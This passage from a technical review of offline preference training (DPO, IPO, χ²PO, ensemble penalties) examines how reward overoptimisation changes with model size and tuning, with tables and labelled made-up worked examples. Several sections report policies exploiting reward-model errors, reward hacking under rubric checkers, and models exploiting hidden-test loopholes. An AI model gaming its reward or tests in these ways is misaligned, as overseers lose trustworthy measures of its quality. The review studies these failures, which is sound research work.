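The gains may fade if overoptimisation weakens as models grow, because pessimism would then have less harm to prevent. Overoptimisation might weaken because larger models generalise better and start out stronger, but a fixed dataset has the same gaps whatever the model's size.

Methods that estimate uncertainty also need their estimates to stay informative. An ensemble helps only if its members disagree where their rewards are wrong. If adapters on the same large model all make the same mistake, their rewards will differ little where a penalty is needed. Methods such as χ²PO and DPO+SFT avoid this risk because they don't estimate uncertainty.

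The remaining disagreement is about which baseline to use. The proofs compare the methods' worst-case guarantees, whereas a developer compares the best model each method produces after tuning. Pessimism could prevent damage in badly tuned runs and still add nothing to a DPO run with a suitable β and stopping point.

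## Whether larger models overoptimise less

In the main study of how model size affects offline preference training, larger models overoptimised less, but the largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters. Other researchers have since found overoptimisation in models with 34 and 35 billion parameters. If very large models do overoptimise less, uncertainty-based and pessimistic methods have less room to improve on DPO.

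### Reward-model size and policy size

Measuring overoptimisation takes many judgements of answer quality, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the small models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one the small model scored highest. Because the gold model had defined the preferences, its score counted as the true quality of an answer.

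As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. With a larger reward model, the gold score peaked higher and later. Policy size made much less difference. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one started out better and gained less. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between it and the small reward model's score.

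A larger DPO model has both a larger policy and a larger implicit reward model. If these results carry over to DPO, the larger model should overoptimise less because it estimates rewards better, and its greater skill at writing answers should matter little. More data might have the same effect as more parameters. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. They warn against extrapolating, partly because a much more capable policy might learn to manipulate its reward model.

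### A later peak or a smaller fall

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the formula

gain in quality = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constant b determines how quickly the gain wears off. It fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while the constant a hardly changed. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b · d, and disappears at 2.7 times that distance.

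As a made-up example, suppose that a = 12 for two models and that b = 6 for the smaller and 5 for the larger, with the gain measured in points of win rate. For the smaller model, a/b − 1 = 1, so the gain peaks at d = e ≈ 2.72, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 and the gain is 6 × 2.72 ≈ 16.3 points.

| KL divergence | Smaller model (b = 6) | Larger model (b = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 17.1 |
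| 7.4 | 16.3 (peak) | 19.0 |
| 16.4 | 14.6 | 20.3 (peak) |
| 49 | 2.3 | 15.9 |
| 100 | −18.2 | 4.9 |

At a KL divergence of 49, the smaller model has lost 14 points from its peak and the larger one only 4.4. But the two curves have the same shape, stretched by different amounts. At four times the KL at which its gain peaks, each model has lost 39% of its best gain, which is 6.3 points for the smaller model and 7.8 for the larger. Under this formula, a larger model overoptimises later, but it loses the same proportion of its best gain if training continues for long enough.

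A later peak makes DPO safer for a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps. If the developer stops at the peak instead, a cautious method can beat DPO only by reaching a higher one. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the peak. It had a similar effect to stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they suspect this result depends on the training settings.

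### DPO, IPO and SLiC from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters

Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in offline training. They used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven values of β, and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers once it reaches a fixed margin. They trained each model for one pass through 92,000 pairs of summaries from TL;DR. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's summaries of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset.

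Under all three losses, win rates rose with the KL budget and then fell. With a loose KL constraint, most runs did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The researchers found a similar rise and fall with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Anthropic-HH.

The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it and showed little or none with IPO. The difference arose partly because the smallest model moved much further from its reference model at the same β. The larger models also reached much better win rates.

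Small models may overoptimise more because they rely more on crude features of the data. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward far better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. But length cannot be the whole cause, because a version of DPO that corrects for length still overoptimised at 2.8 billion parameters.

Another cause of overoptimisation, the ambiguity of the DPO loss, has no obvious connection with model size. In the earlier example with answers a, b and c, the loss was at its lowest even when the policy gave half its probability to c, which had not been compared with anything. Rafailov and colleagues prove that contradictory labels can leave infinitely many such policies. They also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference, and much of its probability moved to sequences outside the data. A larger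 network trained with the same loss may still reach a better solution, but the loss does not guarantee one.

The fitted curves are weak evidence of what happens far beyond the peak. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. At twice the peak distance, their formula predicts that 61% of the best gain remains, while the quadratic predicts that none does. Each win rate also has a standard error of about 3 points, because it comes from only 256 prompts.

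All three Pythia models were trained with the same learning rate and batch size, which may have suited some sizes better than others. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) estimates the best learning rate for DPO separately at five sizes of Qwen3, and the estimates depend on whether one selects for low validation loss or good downstream scores. Some of the apparent effect of size on the Pythia models could therefore come from how well the settings suited each model.

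### Offline training at 35 billion parameters

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Shi, Land and colleagues extended the offline evidence to much larger models. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC, with six settings for each. They used a separate reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models.

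At both 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, the best answers came from policies that gave the chosen answers a moderate probability. Policies that gave them a higher or lower probability produced worse answers. A curve fitted to these results had 24% less error than a straight line for the smaller model and 26% less for the larger one. The pattern was therefore about as clear in the larger model, though these percentages do not measure how far quality fell.

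The timing of the decline doesn't show a benefit from size either. On UltraFeedback, the 7-billion-parameter model began to decline under DPO and IPO after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the data. On a larger private dataset, some runs of the 35-billion-parameter model declined after 500 steps, within the first sixth of the data. Because the datasets differed, these results don't establish that the larger model overoptimised sooner. But it did still overoptimise, and performance also rose and then fell in Barla and colleagues' DPO runs on Yi-34B.

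Shi and colleagues also tested DPO+SFT on the 35-billion-parameter model. The supervised term had little effect on quality unless it changed the probability of the chosen answers, and the model could still overoptimise with it. Runs that gave the chosen answers similar probabilities had similar win rates, whether or not they used the term. This suggests that, at this size, tuning β could achieve much of what the supervised term does.

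Developers also run offline DPO on larger models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports sweeps over the learning rate, β and batch size, and averages the results for its 70-billion-parameter model over groups of skills. These averages help developers choose settings, but they don't show how quality changes as a policy moves away from its reference model.

### Larger policies trained with fresh feedback

Most other recent measurements by model size come from online training, in which a judge scores new answers as the policy changes. They separate policy size from judge quality, as Gao and colleagues did.

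Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with online DPO for about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter judges either reasoned before choosing between two stories or chose directly. A 32-billion-parameter model then rated the policies on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Policy size | When quality peaked with the reasoning judge | Lead of the direct judge's policy at its peak (95% interval) |
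|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Near the end | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7 billion | Near the end | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4 billion | About step 320 | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 8 billion | About step 130 | 302 (158 to 573) |

With the reasoning judge, larger policies peaked earlier, but the largest reached the highest peak. With the direct judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy was still near its best at step 450. A larger policy may therefore exploit a flawed judge's weaknesses sooner but do well with a better judge. The comparison depends heavily on the 32-billion-parameter rater, which also judges without reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare the best stories from two of the 4-billion-parameter settings, the policies trained with direct judges won only 42 of 80 times.

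Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found no benefit from policy size. They trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. At every stage, they took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged newly satisfied and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. With a stronger checker, the share for the 7-billion-parameter policy stayed between 15% and 21%.

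Larger judges usually help. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter policy did best with a 14-billion-parameter direct judge. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter policy drifted towards longer answers when it learned from a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but drifted much less with a 72-billion-parameter one. But larger judges aren't always more robust. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on answers designed to fool them, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones from other developers.

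This fits the results of Gao and colleagues, and it suggests that larger DPO models may overoptimise less, since their implicit rewards should improve with size. But offline DPO never scores the policy's new answers during training, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about DPO.

Comparisons between finished models are even weaker evidence. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that more capable coding models show a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the best have some gap. Those models differ in training as well as size, and training can matter far more. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while a related model of the same size with extra reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time.

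### Extrapolating to 70 billion parameters and beyond

The largest Pythia model is 6.9 times the size of the smallest. A model of 70 billion parameters would be about ten times the size of the largest, and one of 700 billion about 100 times, so a forecast for either would extrapolate over a wider range of sizes than the data cover. With only three sizes, it is also hard to tell whether the improvement is steady or already slowing.

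In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reviews how various risks change with model size and notes that most comparisons use two to five sizes from one family. Canale also proves that if a problem is the sum of several parts, each following its own power law, the parts that shrink slowest or grow fastest dominate as models get larger. Extrapolating from small models then underestimates the problem in larger ones. Overoptimisation could well have this structure. For example, reliance on length might fade with size, while errors on answers that the data do not cover might barely change.

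Such flattening has occurred in reinforcement learning for models that handle both images and text. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rate of reward hacking under one type of reward fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 19.1% at 8 billion. A power law through those two points predicts 8.6% at 32 billion, but the measured rate was 18.3%. Extrapolating from the three smallest of the four sizes would therefore have badly underestimated the rate at the largest, though offline DPO may not behave the same way.

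The amount of preference data may also limit how far a policy can usefully move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on the gain in reward:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of answers in the data that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true rewards. If p = 1, then with the 62,600 pairs that Shi and colleagues used, the bound stops rising at a KL divergence of 11.7. Ten times as many pairs would move that point only to 14.0. In experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, curves of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain.

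The bound does not include model size, which suggests that the best stopping point might depend mainly on the data. But Aouad and colleagues assume that knowing the reward of one answer gives no information about the reward of another. This assumption rules out the kind of generalisation that could let a larger model learn more from the same pairs.

The Pythia trend makes it somewhat more likely than not that a 70-billion-parameter model would overoptimise later than a 7-billion-parameter one trained on the same pairs with the same β. It isn't enough to estimate how much later, or how much smaller the fall would be at a matched KL divergence. The trend is too short to predict even the direction confidently for models a hundred times larger than the largest Pythia model.

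## Whether uncertainty estimates stay useful in larger models

Even if very large models still overoptimise, an uncertainty penalty can help only if it falls mainly on answers whose rewards are overestimated. Ensemble members disagree less as models grow, but in language models this decline is slow, and disagreement still identifies many of the errors. Errors that all members share are a bigger problem, because most ensembles in this field start from a single pretrained model.

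### What a penalty needs

Suppose a reward model estimates answer A's reward at 1.4 when its true reward is 0.5, and correctly estimates answer B's reward at 1. The cautious reward is again the estimate minus λ times the uncertainty.

| | Uncertainty of A | Uncertainty of B | Cautious rewards of A and B, λ = 1 | Cautious rewards of A and B, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
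| Larger model, ranking kept | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.10 and 0.95 | 0.80 and 0.90 |
| Larger model, ranking lost | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.35 and 0.90 | 1.30 and 0.80 |

In the small model, the penalty with λ = 1 correctly puts B ahead. In the second row both uncertainties have halved, so A wins at λ = 1, but doubling λ restores the original cautious rewards exactly. In the third row all members of the ensemble overrate A by about the same amount, so they hardly disagree about it. No value of λ puts B ahead in this case, because raising λ widens A's lead.

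A developer who keeps the λ that worked at 8 billion parameters could therefore see the gain fade at 70 billion only because the penalty has weakened. PEPO's main version has no λ to raise, since it takes the minimum over its members. If the members agree more, that minimum moves closer to a plain average.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a mathematical example of each case. In a linear model whose weights the data only partly determine, the ensemble's variance is wrong by a constant factor that depends on how widely the starting weights vary, and rescaling would fix this. But if training leads every ensemble member to the same solution, their disagreement disappears even though the gaps in the data remain, so rescaling can't help.

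### Wider networks disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls the loss of disagreement in larger models "epistemic uncertainty collapse". Kirsch starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles.

1. Train many networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and divide them into groups.
2. Average the predictions within each group. The larger the group, the closer its average comes to the average over all the networks that training could have produced.
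3. All the group averages approach the same value, so the groups stop disagreeing, even about inputs unlike anything in the training data.

The networks within each group still disagree as much as before, but the averaging hides their disagreement. Kirsch suggests that a wide network does something similar internally, because each layer adds up the outputs of many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles.

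Kirsch first tested the explicit version with 24 ResNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. As Kirsch combined the networks into larger groups, going from 24 single networks to two groups of 12, the groups disagreed far less about photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. The disagreement also became slightly worse at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones, as measured by the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. This measure depends only on how the images are ranked. Some of the decline in separation may have come from having fewer groups to compare, since two values give a much noisier estimate of spread than 24.

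The test on wider networks had a different result. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and made their layers up to 64 times as wide. As width increased, the networks disagreed less and accuracy stayed about the same, but the ensembles got slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images (pictures of clothing). Disagreement fell most on the familiar digits, which may be why ranking images by disagreement still worked. This resembles the second row of the table, where a larger λ repairs the penalty. The result may not generalise, because Kirsch notes that other researchers found much worse detection in wider networks trained on CIFAR-10.

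Kirsch also recovered hidden disagreement from a single wide network by switching off different rows and columns of its weights. This produced ten sub-networks, chosen to fit the training data while overlapping as little as possible. They disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. However, they were no better than the intact network at detecting unfamiliar images, and by one measure they were worse. In large pretrained vision models, Kirsch treated the predictions from different regions of an image as an ensemble, with mixed results. These findings fit the idea of hidden averaging but don't prove it, and they come mostly from image classifiers.

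### Disagreement in language models

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much language models of similar size disagree about the next token. They made 72 comparisons between public models, including Pythia and Qwen, and trained a family of small character-level models. Disagreement fell with model size, in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20.

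If this trend held from 7 to 70 billion parameters, disagreement would fall by 17% to 37%. The disagreement measure behaves like a variance, so a penalty based on the standard deviation would shrink by only 9% to 21%. A slightly larger λ would offset this.

For Qwen models, a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement between ensemble members by about 24% and the error they share by about 47%, so disagreement accounts for a growing fraction of the total error. How fast that fraction grows depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach, which researchers can only estimate.

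Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested the ranking, using strong reference models such as Qwen2.5-72B to estimate how wrong each prediction was. In the larger public models, ensemble disagreement predicted these errors better than a single model's own uncertainty about the next token. This is the best evidence that ensembles continue to identify errors as language models grow. But a penalty has to rank different answers to the same prompt after training has pushed the policy towards overrated ones, which is harder than ranking errors in ordinary text.

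The result also applies mainly to models with separate pretraining. Few developers would pretrain a 70-billion-parameter model several times to build an ensemble, and sharing the early training removes most of the disagreement between members. According to a formula that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to their character-level models, members that share the first half of training disagree 63% less than independently trained models, and about 82% less if they share the first 90%.

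LoRA reduces disagreement further. Pairs of adapters on a checkpoint about five-eighths of the way through training disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as fully trained branches from the same checkpoint. Combined with the formula, this means the adapters have roughly 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a training term that rewards disagreement, though not with LoRA. The ensemble's members disagreed more, but each became less accurate, and the ensemble barely improved.

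These adapters were trained by continuing ordinary pretraining. Adapters trained on preferences might disagree more, particularly if each one sees different pairs, as in PEPO. But they would still share a starting point, so if pretraining has led a model to associate length with quality, every adapter begins with that bias and keeps it unless the preference pairs correct it.

### Errors that every member shares

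Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models from one pretrained checkpoint have in common. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. Models of the same size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Each model then picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and the other models scored its choice. The average rewards were:

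| Reward-model size | Scored by the model that chose | Scored by others from the same checkpoint | Scored by models from other checkpoints | Share of the overestimate visible within one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 27% |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 29% |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 47% |

A model overrates the option it chooses, partly because errors that raise an option's score also make the model more likely to choose it. Models from the same checkpoint repeat much of this overestimate, and an ensemble of them cannot detect the repeated part. The last column gives the share it can detect, using scores from other checkpoints as the standard. This share grew with model size. It also grew, from 36% to 59%, on a dialogue task in which models picked the best of 32 answers. Like the results for next-token prediction, this suggests that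 ensembles from one checkpoint do not become useless as models grow.

However, the comparison cannot reveal mistakes that all five checkpoints share. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes by training policies against ensembles that included all five. On the dialogue task, about half of the policy's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the dataset. Summaries roughly doubled in length, but policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes, so disagreement between members did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

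*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Adding ensemble members removes their independent errors, but the policy converges to the one that is best under the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

Combining different pretrained models should help more than repeating the same one. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that disagreement among a few language models of similar size identifies confident but wrong answers, which a single model repeats with little variation. The developer of the largest model may have no other model of that size, and would then have to rely on smaller ones.

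### Reward-model ensembles from 7 million to 3 billion parameters

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether penalising disagreement between reward models improves a policy. They followed Gao and colleagues in using a larger "gold" reward model to supply the preferences. They trained each ensemble's five reward models from the same pretrained checkpoint and on the same data, but with different random seeds. To combine the five rewards, they compared the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

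Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models, choosing from up to 12,500 answers per prompt, raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. With flipped labels, the improvement was about 75%, though averaging the ensemble's scores led to overoptimisation, while taking the minimum score or penalising variance did not. In reinforcement learning, either of the latter two methods prevented overoptimisation when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

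The reward models also disagreed more when the policy began to exploit errors. With flipped labels, the variance among them grew about 2.5 times during training under the plain average, but only about 20% under the variance penalty.

Coste and colleagues repeated the test with flipped labels for reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The minimum and the variance penalty still beat a single reward model at the largest size, which was nearly as large as the policy. The results by size appear only as bar charts, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement shrinks as the reward model grows.

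Coste and colleagues call their setup offline because they collect no new preferences during training, but their reward models score the policy's new answers throughout, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. By contrast, a penalty in the DPO loss can act only on the answers in the dataset, so these results are indirect evidence about offline methods.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and larger reward models, and their results are less favourable to the penalty. The win rates below, in percent, compare the answer the reward models chose with an unselected answer from the same policy. A larger T5 reward model was the judge, and each ensemble combined all five checkpoints.

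| Reward-model size | Summaries: one model | Summaries: average | Summaries: average − standard deviation | Dialogue: one model | Dialogue: average | Dialogue: average − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| 770 million | 79.2 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| 3 billion | 85.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.6 | 79.7 |

Averaging several models helped at least as much at 3 billion parameters as at 220 million. Adding pessimism by subtracting the standard deviation did better than averaging alone only for summaries at the smallest size. On the dialogue task it did worse, and the gap grew with model size from 0.4 to 1.9 points. The benefit of these ensembles therefore came from averaging, and the case for adding pessimism got weaker as the models got larger.

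This was a mild test, though. Choosing the best of 64 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 3.2, compared with 8.4 for the best of 12,500, so there was less overoptimisation to prevent. The researchers also used the same penalty weight at every size.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy further. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and the weakest KL penalty, subtracting the standard deviation raised the judge's score by 0.03 to 0.04 for ensembles built from five checkpoints, but lowered it by 0.08 to 0.19 for ensembles built from one. The differences are small relative to scores of about 2.5, but single-checkpoint ensembles are the easiest kind for developers of very large models to build.

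### Several heads on one model, and last-layer uncertainty

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reduced the computing resources an ensemble needs by sharing nearly the whole network. Their reward model has three output layers, or heads, that each compute a reward from the same internal representation, and the policy learns from the lowest of the three rewards. With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the shared model did about as well as three separate reward models, and both did better than a single reward model.

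The result is encouraging for very large models because extra heads take almost no memory. But three separate models that start from one checkpoint share many errors, so heads that match them may still miss those errors. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues cite an earlier study of summarisation in which ensembles of heads had better-calibrated probabilities, but the ensembles' uncertainty estimates were only weakly related to their errors. They suggest that their own results differ because of the choice of task.

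Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid ensembles altogether. A reward model's last layer represents each answer as a list of numbers, e, and multiplies them by learned weights to get the reward. Their uncertainty estimate measures how unusual e is compared with the answers in the preference data:

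uncertainty = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = kI + the sum of e eᵀ over all answers in the data

Here b and k are constants and I is the identity matrix. Suppose e has two components and k = 1. If 100 answers in the data are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1), M is diagonal with entries 101 and 2. The uncertainty is then 0.10b for another (1, 0) answer and 0.71b for another (0, 1) answer, about seven times as much. A developer computes M once from a finished reward model, so the method would take little compute even at 70 billion parameters.

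Zhang and colleagues' training method, ADVPO, finds the last-layer weights, within the range of uncertainty, that give the policy the lowest reward relative to a set of acceptable reference answers. It then trains the policy on the rewards those weights produce. An ordinary penalty uses the worst case for each answer separately, even if no single set of weights could produce all those worst cases at once. ADVPO is less pessimistic because it applies the same set of weights to every answer. In a test with known true rewards, they found that their uncertainty estimate tracked the gap between estimated and true reward and signalled overoptimisation.

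ADVPO's uncertainty estimate grows with distance from the data, so it could catch errors that an ensemble misses when all its members extrapolate in the same way. But it relies on the reward model's last layer to represent good and bad answers differently, and the theorem behind it assumes an infinitely wide network. It might also have missed the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found, because 8% of the answers in the data were already lists, so the format was familiar. ADVPO needs fresh answers from the policy during training. Its uncertainty formula could be used to weight pairs in a DPO loss, but that would be a different method and need its own test.

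### Calibration of reward models up to 32 billion parameters

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty estimates across a wider range of sizes, with reward models built on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each method gives every answer a reward and an interval around that reward. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two answers in a pair do not overlap. The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes.

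The score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off, but confident mistakes decreased more slowly than confident correct predictions increased. The researchers used the same multiplier to set the width of the intervals at every model size. Some of the overconfidence could therefore come from intervals that were too narrow, which a larger multiplier would correct, as a larger λ did in the example with answers A and B.

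Calibration remained reasonable in most cases. If a method's upper limit for the chance that annotators prefer an answer is 70%, they should prefer such answers no more than 70% of the time. The average violation of these limits was usually below four percentage points, but it jumped for an ensemble of 20 small heads on a general-purpose Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* suggests this may be due to overfitting. The jump is a reason for caution, but it occurred with only one method and one type of starting model, which is too little evidence to establish a trend.

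The starting model often mattered more than the method. Estimates that use a fixed internal representation did much better when the model had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. One of these estimates, which uses almost the same formula as Zhang and colleagues, scored best in most settings. A very large model that represents answer quality well might therefore provide useful uncertainty estimates with little computation.

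*RewardUQ* does the least large-scale testing on the two methods closest to those in offline preference optimisation. One is an ensemble of LoRA adapters, and the other trains with DPO and randomly switches off inputs to the last layer to see how much the implicit reward changes. *RewardUQ* includes them only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they need. It also measures uncertainty on a benchmark's existing answers, whereas an uncertainty penalty would have to work on answers from a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model.

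## Whether the gains survive a well-tuned baseline

Researchers who compared many DPO variants under common conditions found that hardly any clearly beat DPO. This is a good reason to distrust small gains over a lightly tuned baseline. It is weaker evidence against pessimistic methods, because the comparisons left out nearly all of them.

### How tuning can create or hide a gain

Poor settings for DPO inflate the measured gain of any method compared with it. The quality lost this way can exceed the whole benefit of preference training. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* reports a gap of about 295 Elo points between the best and worst combinations of learning rate and β for a 4-billion-parameter model, so the best would win about 85% of comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on its starting model by 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before training.

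Cautious methods are especially likely to benefit from comparison with a poorly tuned baseline because they are less sensitive to bad settings. Huang and colleagues found that χ²PO performed far better than DPO when β was too small or training ran too long, but about the same at the best settings.

The best settings also change with model size, so the artefact can grow or shrink. As a made-up example, suppose DPO and a cautious rival both reach a win rate of 60% at every size when each has its best learning rate. Each doubling or halving of that rate costs DPO 6 points and the rival 2. If researchers use one learning rate for all sizes, they will measure these gains:

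| Model | Best learning rate (millionths) | Apparent gain at a rate of 1 | Apparent gain at a rate of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Large | 0.25 | 8 | 0 |

One team would report that the gain grows with size and the other that it fades, although the true gain is zero throughout.

Real settings shift in a similar way. For five sizes of Qwen3, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* ranks the same nine combinations of learning rate and β by the quality of the chat answers they produce. The rankings agreed fairly well between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and among 4, 8 and 14 billion, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. Reusing settings from another dataset also did more harm in larger models. The best combination for one preference dataset was also the best of the nine on UltraFeedback at 0.6 billion parameters, but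 the worst at 8 and 14 billion. Each combination had only one training run, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

### Twenty losses at 1.5 billion parameters

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants in a single codebase, so that only the loss and its settings differed. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model five times with each loss, using different random seeds. Li built the preference pairs from the model's own solutions to GSM8K's training problems and measured each trained model's accuracy on 1,319 test problems.

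With 19 comparisons, the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive on average. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19, a standard correction, and required a p-value below 0.0026. These are the variants most relevant to caution, along with the best and worst:

| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
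| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| RobustDPO | 50.89 | 2.13 | +1.12 | 0.44 |
| CDPO (conservative DPO) | 50.72 | 1.89 | +0.96 | 0.49 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| RDPO | 46.79 | 2.47 | −2.97 | 0.08 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

Eleven variants scored above DPO and eight below, but only SimPO differed significantly from DPO in the corrected test, and it scored lower. Li describes RobustDPO as distributionally robust and RDPO as having a robust divergence penalty, so neither is necessarily the robust loss for noisy labels discussed earlier. The list does not include χ²PO, PEPO or any method that estimates uncertainty.

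The two leading variants both discourage the chosen answer's probability from falling. ORPO includes a supervised term, as DPO+SFT does, and DPOP normally adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference model. However, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 54.4% in Li's main comparison at this size, so ORPO's lead may come mostly from imitating correct solutions rather than from the preference comparisons.

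The experiment was too small to rule out useful gains. Li states that five seeds are enough to detect a difference of 1 point, but the results vary too much between runs for that. With a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, a variant would need a true lead of roughly 7.5 points for an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. For conservative DPO, an ordinary 95% interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 4, so the results are compatible with no benefit or with a benefit larger than many published ones.

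Li also found that a bug kept the code from passing the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the training data, so runs with different seeds saw the same examples in the same order. Li fixed this and repeated the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, where DPO's score fell from 51.2% to an average of 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. In the test of 20 losses, 12 ended training with exactly the same loss value for all five seeds, so it is unclear what the variation in their accuracy measures.

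Li did not tune the baseline either. DPO ran with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the variants used default settings. Li argues that tuning would probably not change the conclusion. But leaving every method untuned only ensures that none got more tuning than another, and doesn't show how well each would perform if tuned.

### SimPO's rise from last to first

Li's main comparison covered four sizes of Qwen 2.5. It included KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. The accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, was:

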